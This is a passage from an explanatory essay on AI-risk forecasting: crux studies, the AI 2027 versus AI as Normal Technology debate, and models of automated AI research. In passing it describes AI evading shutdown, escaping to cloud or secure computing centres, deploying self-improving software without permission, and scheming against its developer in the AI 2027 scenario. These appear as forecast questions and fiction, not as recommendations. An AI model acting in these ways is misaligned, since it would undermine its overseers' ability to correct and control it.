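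If METR found something, the gap would widen, because Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points and Blake's by only 0.02. All the expected narrowing comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael's estimate falls slightly. The two estimates would not meet in the middle in either case.

Even this narrowing depends on how the measure handles their disagreement about the odds of a finding. Yael puts the chance at 31.5%, so her average forecast after the answer is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, the same as her starting forecast. Nobody who reasons consistently can expect a question to lower her own forecast. But Blake thinks a finding is less likely and so expects Yael's forecast to fall to about 21.1% on average. The expected narrowing is a compromise between these two calculations.

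A powerful convergent crux therefore requires two people who disagree about whether an event will happen but agree about what it would mean. In the report's invented example, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%, so finding out whether it happened would remove 99.3% of their disagreement. Blake and Yael are close to the opposite case. Their estimates of the probability of a METR finding differ by a factor of two, while their estimates of the risk after such a finding differ by a factor of about 140.

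For some real pairs, a single question should close more of the gap. One question was whether an AI would, without being asked, write software that is better at writing AI software and deploy it without permission. Pascal, a concerned participant, gave this a 75% chance, and Ash, a sceptic, gave it 10%. The answer should close about 22% of the gap between them. But such pairs were rare, and the figure for the typical pair was 5%. This is good evidence that differing expectations for 2030 explain little of the dispute, at least as far as single questions can show.

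### Questions that push people apart

The most divergent crux was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would say by 2030 that their estimate of existential risk had halved. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, gave this a 20% chance. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if it happened and rise to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, gave it a 1% chance and would keep the same estimate either way. Because of Claire's doubt, their combined forecast puts more weight than Riley's on the researchers not reporting this, which would raise Riley's estimate. The gap between Riley's and Claire's estimates should therefore grow by about 10%.

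The arithmetic is the same as for Blake and Yael, with the sign reversed. If a concerned person fears a warning sign that the sceptic thinks unlikely, she worries less when it does not appear, and their views converge. If she hopes for good news that the sceptic thinks unlikely, she worries more when it does not come, and their views diverge. Most of the list fits this pattern. The convergent cruxes include a sudden hundredfold fall in the computing that AI needs and a disaster caused by AI. The divergent ones include an international pause in AI research, a solution to the alignment problem and new American regulation.

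### Growth and capability

Most questions about economic growth and new AI abilities were weak cruxes, although people often cite both when arguing about AI risk. More than half of the participants on each side would learn nothing about AI risk from whether US growth averages 4% a year between 2023 and 2030. Some thought growth and risk were unrelated, and others pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

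For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether world output would rise by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Their median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic's forecast was below every concerned participant's. If this happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about AI, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their level of concern. Some thought such growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control it. For the typical pair, this question was a divergent crux.

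Capability questions had a different weakness. One group gave a 65% chance that AI would write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, which is also one of the tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, and the other gave 70%. Success would therefore be almost no evidence of which group forecasts AI better. It would not change the median sceptic's view of the risk either, because the sceptics doubted whether a capable AI would want to kill everyone and whether it could.

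AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 is probably similar. The tournament's superforecasters had expected it in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but a sceptic could admit a ten-year error about mathematics and still think extinction very unlikely.

A few questions may have failed because of their wording. One was whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said the answer depended entirely on who judged them. The METR question covered similar behaviour but required more of the models, and it did much better.

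### The next thousand years

The groups were closer on longer-run questions. They estimated the probability of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The table shows the median probabilities. Each row's median was calculated separately, so the columns do not add up.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
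| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, but the sceptics expected it to take over slowly. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use what it had built. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

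This is good evidence that timing is a large part of the dispute. The closeness of 40% and 30% is less impressive, because nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead and the wider definition makes agreement easier. The two groups also disagree widely about an outcome before 2100 that is less extreme than extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

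### Different starting points

The evidence for the fourth explanation, a difference in worldview, comes mostly from what participants wrote. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something smarter.

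One concerned participant, called Teshi in the report, traced the gap between the groups to which outcome people treat as the default. If extinction requires four independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of 50%, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If survival instead requires four such things to go right, the risk is about 94%. The difference comes entirely from the choice of list, and neither group could prove that its list was right.

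This explanation fits how little each group trusted the other's experts. But the study did not measure worldviews separately from opinions about AI, so it can't show which shaped the other.

### Waiting for 2030

Almost all the cruxes have deadlines around 2030. The METR question could resolve "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve "no" before 31 December 2030. People can still update their forecasts in the meantime. Suppose Yael had spread her 31.5% probability of a "yes" over the period from the end of the study, as a constant yearly risk, and 2026 ends with no finding after three and a half years. The chance of one in the remaining four years is then about 18%. If her conditional forecasts have not changed, her probability of catastrophe should fall from 22.9% to 21.4%.

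The wording could cause disagreement before then. A "yes" requires models that can evade deactivation "in the wild", shown in real conditions or a close simulation. This might mean renting computers from several cloud companies so that a copy survives when one account closes, or it might mean breaking into secure computing centres and hiding there, which is far harder. One sceptic warned that all three abilities might appear in a weak form, as a "Yes, but only barely". Evaluators use their own standards to judge what counts as effective, and a panel decides if they disagree. If a result satisfied only the easier reading, Blake and Yael could still disagree about whether the event had happened.

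### How far to trust conditional forecasts

The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version of the study, but the sample is only 22 people. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not estimate how divided experts are in general. The funder's staff recommended or approved the concerned participants, and other concerned researchers might have named different cruxes. Chance could also explain the order of many questions in the ranking, though the concerned group's top few questions held up when the researchers tested for it.

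A bigger problem is that conditional forecasts are hard to make, and there is little evidence that anyone makes them well. Some of the participants' conditional forecasts contradicted their other answers. If a sceptic puts the overall risk at 0.1%, but gives an event a 20% chance and says that it would raise the risk to 1%, the cases where the event happens contribute 20% × 1% = 0.2%. That is twice the overall estimate, so the risk if the event didn't happen would have to be negative. The researchers dropped 13 such answers, about 2% of the total.

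Coherent answers could also change considerably with more thought. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, which was below the group's starting point and so implied that the disasters would lower the group's estimate of the risk. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

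Participants may also have imagined different events when given the same description. If a model is said to have "resisted shutdown", someone who fears AI may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a technicality. People can also mispredict their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to barely change their view of the risk, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because politicians had started paying attention.

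### Asking language models for cruxes

Finding and testing 250 ideas took many hours of expert time, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models can do some of the work. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, a model proposed a smaller question that would resolve within a given 30-day window. A separate model then determined when and how the smaller question resolved, and the researchers compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before that resolution with its average in the 24 hours after. A crux scored higher the further the price moved, as measured by the same divergence, and a question too vague to resolve scored zero.

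This method doesn't rely on people reporting their own conditional forecasts, because trades show how much traders update. But prices move for many reasons, so Dai and colleagues also measured price movements around random times. The best models beat that baseline only narrowly. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, cite scores of 0.016 bits for the top model and 0.007 for random timing. A market that starts at 50% would have to move to about 57% to score 0.016 and to about 55% to score 0.007. More capable models proposed better cruxes, with a correlation of 0.90 between crux scores and general ability, although eight models is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

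The method suits questions that attract active trading and resolve within months, so it would be hard to use on extinction by 2100.

Reber and colleagues tested whether models can name the cruxes in their own forecasts. They had models forecast 59 American college basketball games nine times each, always from the same set of scouting reports. They compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which they differed. They also asked the same model, which had read all the reports, to predict those questions in advance. For one game, the model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about free throws. One question that did divide them was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

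The predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle of the two lists would have. The same happened on 15 questions from Metaculus, but this test was less fair because the model making the predictions had not seen the web searches behind the forecasts. Identifying the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many. The reliable method was to produce many forecasts and compare them, which takes more computing and can't be done before the forecasts exist.

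## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two views with similar short-term predictions

Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to become extremely powerful this century, and they argued mainly about whether it would be deadly. Two other teams disagree about how much AI will change the world and how soon. One published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025, and the other published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks later. That July, people from both sides met at a workshop and looked for near-term events they strongly disagreed about, but couldn't find any.

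### A laboratory that speeds itself up

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that sets out to automate AI research. Each model helps build the next one, which therefore arrives sooner and can do more of the research. The scenario measures this acceleration with a progress multiplier, where a multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its methods as much in one week as its staff would in three weeks without AI.

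| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write well-specified code quickly, under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Design and run experiments almost as well as top human experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Do any coding task the best engineer can, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with high-level feedback from people | 10 |
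| September 2027 | Outperform every human at AI research | 50 |

In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander summarised the scenario as an "intelligence explosion" in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 assumes that automated coding speeds up AI progress far less than it expands the coding workforce. In its scenario, OpenBrain's coding workforce in March 2027 is equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running at thirty times human speed. But the company's methods improve only four times as fast, because extra code has diminishing value and good judgement about which experiments to run is still scarce. This fourfold multiplier applies only to better methods, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes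 from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so even a multiplier of 10 would speed up overall progress only about fivefold.

The team chose 2027 because it was the year they considered most likely for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They expect rapid change but fear where it may lead. In their story, the most advanced system develops its own goals and is willing to scheme against the company that built it.

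### Limits outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the rival essay. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the essay's argument as a long causal chain between what AI can do and how it affects society. Somebody invents a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from software. Language models were the invention and AI code editors were the product. In the next stage, individuals use the editors to make simple apps for themselves, and eventually software might become extremely personalised.

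Different factors limit the speed of each stage. AI that improved its own design would speed up the invention of methods, but it could not make a hospital change its procedures or a parliament amend a law. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly. They object to being called AI sceptics, since they compare AI to electricity and think it could eventually automate most cognitive work.

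They note that almost a year after OpenAI first put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They also think people misread the statistic that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, because those users were curious early adopters and two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. The next 100 million took roughly another year.

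The figure for thinking models is weaker evidence than it looks because users at that time had to select those models themselves. The guide reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to select the model automatically. This product change removed that barrier within weeks. The barriers in the later stages are harder to remove. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the consequences of the delay.

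### A search for disagreement

The workshop took place at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. For a day and a half, people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed how far AI could automate AI research. Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the scenario team attended. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) published the findings in *When AI Builds AI*.

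Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher who also attended the workshop, then brought the two teams together to write about what they agreed on. The joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, was published in Asterisk in November 2025. In it, they say they had looked for strongly held near-term disagreements at the workshop and were "all quite surprised when the effort failed".

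AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology make similar forecasts for the next few years because both teams expect AI to remain a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and work with others at least as well as top humans. Until then, they expect that when AI takes over one task, people will move to another and something else will limit the pace of change. Both teams also agree that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, accept that their view would have failed in that case.

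Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, his co-author Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. They attributed the shift to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. All three therefore agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that early 2029 would probably look much like today, though in their case "only barely".

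AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology could both say that strong AGI "probably" won't exist by the start of 2029 and still disagree in a way that can be tested. Suppose AI 2027 puts the chance that it won't exist by then at 60%, and AI as Normal Technology puts it at 97%. If strong AGI doesn't exist by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.97 / 0.60, or about 1.6, in favour of AI as Normal Technology. If it does, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.03, or about 13, in favour of AI 2027. The two teams could also bet. If the AI 2027 team paid the other team $20 for a promise of $100 should strong AGI arrive in time, it would expect to gain $20 by its own estimate, and the other team would expect to gain $17 by theirs.

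The workshop was looking for events on which the two sides held confident, opposing views, so it would have missed a gap like this one. Such a bet would also be hard to arrange because Narayanan and Kapoor say that dated scenarios are meaningful only within their opponents' worldview, and that people may not be able to tell even afterwards whether anyone has built AGI. They would first have to agree to a definition of AGI and a judge.

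### Four models of automated research

Workshop participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four, which they call explosion, fizzle, Amdahl's law and the expanding pie.

Amdahl's law comes from computer science. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest alone, then

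overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 80 of them writing code and running experiments, and 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. AI speeds up only the coding and experiments.

| Speed-up of coding and experiments | Days for that part | Days for the rest | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1.0 |
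| 2 times | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5.0 |

Speeding up four-fifths of the work 100 times instead of 10 times saves only about a week more. In this model, AI research gets faster but stays at a manageable pace, and people remain closely involved because they do the part of the work that limits its speed.

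The formula also helps to show why a sceptic could accept AI 2027's story up to March 2027 but doubt the next six months. In March, superhuman coders cut coding time to almost nothing but only quadruple the pace, which is what Amdahl's law would give if coding had been 75% of the work. For the multiplier to reach 50 by September, the rest of the work must take at most 2% of the original total time. That work includes waiting for experiments to run, and the story adds no computers to run them on, so better-chosen experiments would have to make up the difference.

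In both the explosion and fizzle models, AI can soon do every part of the work. The models differ in whether AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing amount of research needed for each further improvement. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months, and each doubling doubles the speed of research. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months if it needs 1.5 times as much research as the first, or 12 × 3 / 2 = 18 months if it needs three times as much.

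| Research needed for each new doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as the last (explosion) | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 3 times as much as the last (fizzle) | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

The dividing line in this example is a factor of 2, below which research speeds up faster than the problems get harder. The two paths are identical for the first twelve months, so an observer at the end of that year could not tell which one the company was on.

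Any intelligence explosion would eventually end. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the method reached its limits. That would still cut the cost by a factor of 32 to 1,024 in about a month.

In the expanding pie model, as AI takes over existing tasks, people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If AI cut the 80 days in the earlier example to 8, researchers might then need an extra 10 days to check the many AI-written results, and the project would take 38 days. Research could move very quickly in this model, but people would remain central to it.

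### One figure, four readings

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, so it needs independent checking.

Someone who believes in an explosion will expect Claude's share of research work, which rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, to approach 100% soon. Someone who believes in a fizzle can accept the same curve and expect each new discovery to take more effort than the last. In the Amdahl view, Claude has taken over the work that is easiest to hand over, and its share will stop rising at some point below 100%. Even if AI did the current 26% instantly, research would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. In the expanding-pie view, the percentage refers to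 today's list of tasks, which will be longer next year.

A rise like this was fairly likely under all four models. If its probability was 70% under one model and 60% under another, the likelihood ratio is only 1.17. This is why Toner and colleagues conclude that new data on automation may not settle the dispute, and that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

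A reader of the joint essay asked whether the world would still be "normal" if AI did 60% to 70% of AI research but people still supplied the creative ideas. The answer is probably yes, because Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 2.5 times at 60% and 3.3 times at 70%. But the answer is no if 70% is just a stage on the way to 98%, and observing 70% would not show which case applies.

### Explaining away a bottleneck

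Toner and colleagues found that each camp relies on assumptions that let it treat contrary evidence as temporary. They give the example of AI models in 2025, which struggled to operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could conclude that the models lacked general intelligence. Someone who expects rapid progress could reply that they only lacked good software, and that their performance will jump once they have it.

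If software is the problem, a model should do much better when it can carry out the same task by sending commands directly to the booking system instead of using a screen and mouse. Suppose a model completes 70 of 100 flight bookings through an ordinary website. Completing 98 with direct commands would support this explanation, but completing 72 and booking some passengers to the wrong city would show that the software was not the main problem. The explanation would also be wrong if the failures continued after developers had spent several years improving the tools.

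GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence for the view that progress will be fast, because changing only the harness raised the model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. But the benchmark's games are tidier than travel websites, which change their layout and have pop-up windows.

Sceptics who expect slow progress have to explain why AI is automating a growing share of research tasks. They answer that those tasks are unusually easy to define, describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will sooner reach the tasks that are hard to automate. To test this, somebody has to identify the hard tasks before AI reaches them. Toner and colleagues call a task "messy" if, for example, its instructions are imprecise, it involves other people, or success is hard to measure. Sceptics could take a list of 200 research tasks and mark the 50 they expect to resist automation for the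 next three years.

If AI's success rate stayed near 10% on the marked tasks while it approached 100% on the others, that would be good evidence of a wall. If the marked tasks followed the same curve as the others with an eighteen-month lag, messiness would only delay progress, and the explanation would fail. A sceptic who then argued that the 50 tasks had never really been messy would be making the kind of repair that Lakatos called degenerating.

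Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their broader thesis is harder to test with this sort of evidence. Interest in their essay surged in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many people. They replied in the guide that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough would be a good reason to adopt or drop their view. This is consistent with their thesis, which concerns AI's effects rather than its capabilities. But they also call the thesis "almost tautological", and evidence can't add much support to a claim that is nearly true by definition. The testable parts of their view are the specific predictions they attach to it.

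### Which measurements would separate the models

Toner and colleagues list fourteen indicators that would help track the automation of AI research. Some would rise in all four models, at least for the next few years.

| Indicator | Would it separate the four models? |
|---|---|
| Length of the tasks AI can complete | No, because all four allow it to grow for years |
| Success on messy tasks | Partly, because lasting failure would favour Amdahl's law |
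| Learning new facts and skills on the job | Partly, for the same reason |
| Benchmarks for engineering | No, because all four expect AI to do this work |
| Benchmarks for conducting experiments | No, for the same reason |
| Benchmarks for research ideas | Yes, because Amdahl's law predicts a plateau |
| Benchmarks for strategy and leadership | Yes, for the same reason |
| How companies divide research spending between staff, AI and computing | Partly, because it shows how far managers trust AI but not whether research is speeding up |
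| Hiring and layoffs of researchers | Hardly, because companies may change their staffing late |
| Size and difficulty of the tasks people hand to AI | Partly, because a plateau would favour Amdahl's law |
| New kinds of work for human researchers | Yes, because only the expanding pie predicts a steady supply |
| Gap between a company's internal and public models | No, because companies hold models back for other reasons too |
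| Pace at which training methods improve | Yes, because it separates an explosion from a fizzle |
| Researchers' own impressions | Weakly, because people misjudge how much AI helps them |

The indicators that would separate the models are mostly the hardest to obtain. When the workshop report came out in January 2026, its authors knew of no benchmarks for research ideas or for strategy and leadership. They also warn that AI may show little progress on these until shortly before it automates everything. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how quickly AI progresses from engineering to experiments to ideas. If AI mastered experiments in half the time it took to master engineering, it might be close to mastering ideas.

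Task length is the easiest indicator to follow because METR already publishes it, but models are reaching the limit of what METR can measure. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. The gap between internal and public models is also an imperfect indicator, because it can widen for reasons unrelated to automated research. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests, which widened the gap.

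The two most useful measurements would be how much work still needs people and how fast training methods are improving. If AI did nearly all the work, an accelerating pace of improvement would point to an explosion and a slowing pace to a fizzle. If people were still needed, rapid improvement would point to the expanding pie and modest improvement to Amdahl's law.

An auditor could measure the pace of improvement by how much computing a company needs to train a model to a fixed standard. If that amount had been halving every twelve months and then began to halve every six, research would be speeding up. A company would also make faster progress if it hired five times as many researchers or bought ten times as many chips, so the auditor would have to allow for both before crediting AI. The companies own the data and release them voluntarily and selectively. Toner and colleagues note that neither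 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's law on frontier models does much to make companies disclose these facts.

A confirmed intelligence explosion inside one laboratory would not settle the larger dispute, because AI as Normal Technology is about what happens outside the laboratory. Some participants thought it obvious that a system able to automate AI research could do most other work. Others thought it would need new data for each field, and that many sciences would still depend on slow trial and error. The number of examples a system needs to learn an unrelated job would help show which group is right. An AI that learned to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples would support the first group, and one that needed 10,000 would support the second.

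### The joint predictions in late 2026

The joint essay of November 2025 contains several statements about AI up to 2029. It gives no probabilities apart from the median dates for strong AGI, and some of the statements are so cautious that they would be hard to refute. Here is how the main ones stood in October 2026.

| Statement in the joint essay | When it can be judged | Position in October 2026 |
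|---|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on all the benchmarks that developers were citing in 2025 | End of 2028 | Well on the way, with disputes over scoring |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Open |
| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Start of 2029 | Open, though some at OpenAI claim AGI |
| AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Early 2029 | In doubt, mainly because of company claims |
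| AI will not work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI | At any time | Probably wrong for some kinds of task |

The AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on all three versions of ARC-AGI. In July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the first version. Whether AI has outscored the best humans on the third version depends on which of Astra's two scores one accepts.

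Flaws in a benchmark can make it impossible to tell whether models have saturated it, as with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, so a perfect programmer who didn't know the quirks of the tests might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score of 90% might reflect memory more than skill.

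AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology have never disagreed much about benchmark scores. AI as Normal Technology expects high scores but holds that they reveal little about whether AI can replace a software engineer. AI 2027 also sees a gap between benchmarks and useful work, but a smaller one. Since both predicted that AI would saturate the benchmarks, saturation will not show which is right.

**Everyday tasks.** The teams wrote that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Almost no outcome could contradict that sentence. To make it testable, they would need to say what failure rate counts as reliable. Travel agents rarely make serious mistakes, so suppose the standard is one serious error in 1,000 bookings. A demonstration of one booking can't show whether an AI meets that standard. The AI would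 have to complete about 3,000 bookings without a serious error before we could be 95% confident that it did, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05.

**New science.** The essay predicts that in early 2029 AI will not be able to discover new science independently. An independent discovery in 2026 would be enough to refute this, since AI is unlikely to lose the ability by 2029. Two companies have made claims that bear on it:

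- Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. "Helped" also falls short of "independently".
- OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, which it says an unreleased model wrote. Many come with proofs that software can check line by line, but OpenAI concedes that the others may contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

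The manuscripts are the more serious challenge. A machine-checked proof is excellent evidence that a theorem is true, but not that it is new or important, or that the model chose the question without human help. Mathematicians need time to assess hundreds of papers. Someone could also object that mathematics isn't science in the essay's sense. If even a few of the results prove to be new, important and the model's own work, the prediction will have failed in substance more than two years early.

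**Working alone.** The essay also says that before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". Six months later, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They had many complaints, including that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google did not say exactly what it counted as human help, and that it released neither the code nor the logs. But they still concluded that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

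This is hard to reconcile with what they signed in November, unless strong AGI has already arrived, which they don't believe. However, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The prediction seems to have been too broad. It fails for certain kinds of software work, but nobody has shown that it fails for most other jobs.

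Both teams signed these statements, so if one proves false, it counts against both. That would favour AI 2027 only to the extent that its team had privately given the event a higher probability, and that team published no probabilities for these events. The essay also records agreement on policy, which does not depend on which team is right. Both teams want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and mechanisms to control AI that would work even if its makers had failed to give it the right goals. They also agree that governments should watch for companies concealing a rapid advance in AI capabilities.

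### What each side has said since

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in his essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he sided with them on the labour market, citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

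Those figures are weak evidence for either view over the other, because both predicted something close to an ordinary economy in 2026. In *AI 2027*, AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026, and only junior software engineers are badly affected. The figures do count against forecasters who expected mass unemployment by now.

Thompson disagreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about risk. He thought AI's capacity to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons made it abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their argument about misuse relies on society's ability to strengthen its defences. It never relied on slow diffusion, because an attacker doesn't need an organisation to adopt AI. Someone could therefore accept their account of the economy but reject their account of safety.

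Kapoor and Narayanan also made predictions about capability: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) already challenges the second prediction. In that study, AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But the study is a preprint, and giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests. Kapoor and Narayanan didn't define what counts as acting against one's own interests, so whether the prediction has failed depends on how that phrase is interpreted.

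Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. That is close to the four months the AI 2027 scenario had cited for the period since 2024. But the scenario's forecast of AI that could handle years-long software tasks by March 2027 depended on the doubling time continuing to shrink.

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the loop at the centre of AI 2027. This is the most useful concession from either side. Their main argument implies that self-improvement would make little difference, because outside limits would hold regardless. By conceding that it would count against their thesis, they give some probability to those limits failing. Suppose someone gives the normal view 80% and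 AI 2027 the other 20%, and thinks self-improvement by 2030 is 5% likely if the normal view is right and 40% likely if AI 2027 is. If it happened, her confidence in the normal view would fall to 33%.

She would first need to know that it had happened. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", but added that people still set its research priorities. Neither company describes self-improvement that runs without people, and both are reporting on their own work.

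Both teams could adopt a measure used in *AI 2027*, which is how much progress would slow without the human researchers. In June 2027 of the story, when the multiplier is 10, removing them would slow OpenBrain's progress by 50%. An outside auditor could ask a real company to let AI run one research programme alone for three months, then compare its progress with that of a similar programme that kept its staff. The two teams could agree in advance that a loss of less than 10%, say, would count as self-improvement under the footnote.

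## Experiments on disputed claims: programmers' speed and unaided AI research

Researchers would need an AI company's cooperation to compare a research programme that AI runs alone with one that keeps its staff. Outside researchers have run smaller experiments on two of the disputed claims: that AI makes programmers faster, and that it can do research without people.

### A trial with sixteen programmers

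In early 2025 METR, the group that measures AI time horizons, tested whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

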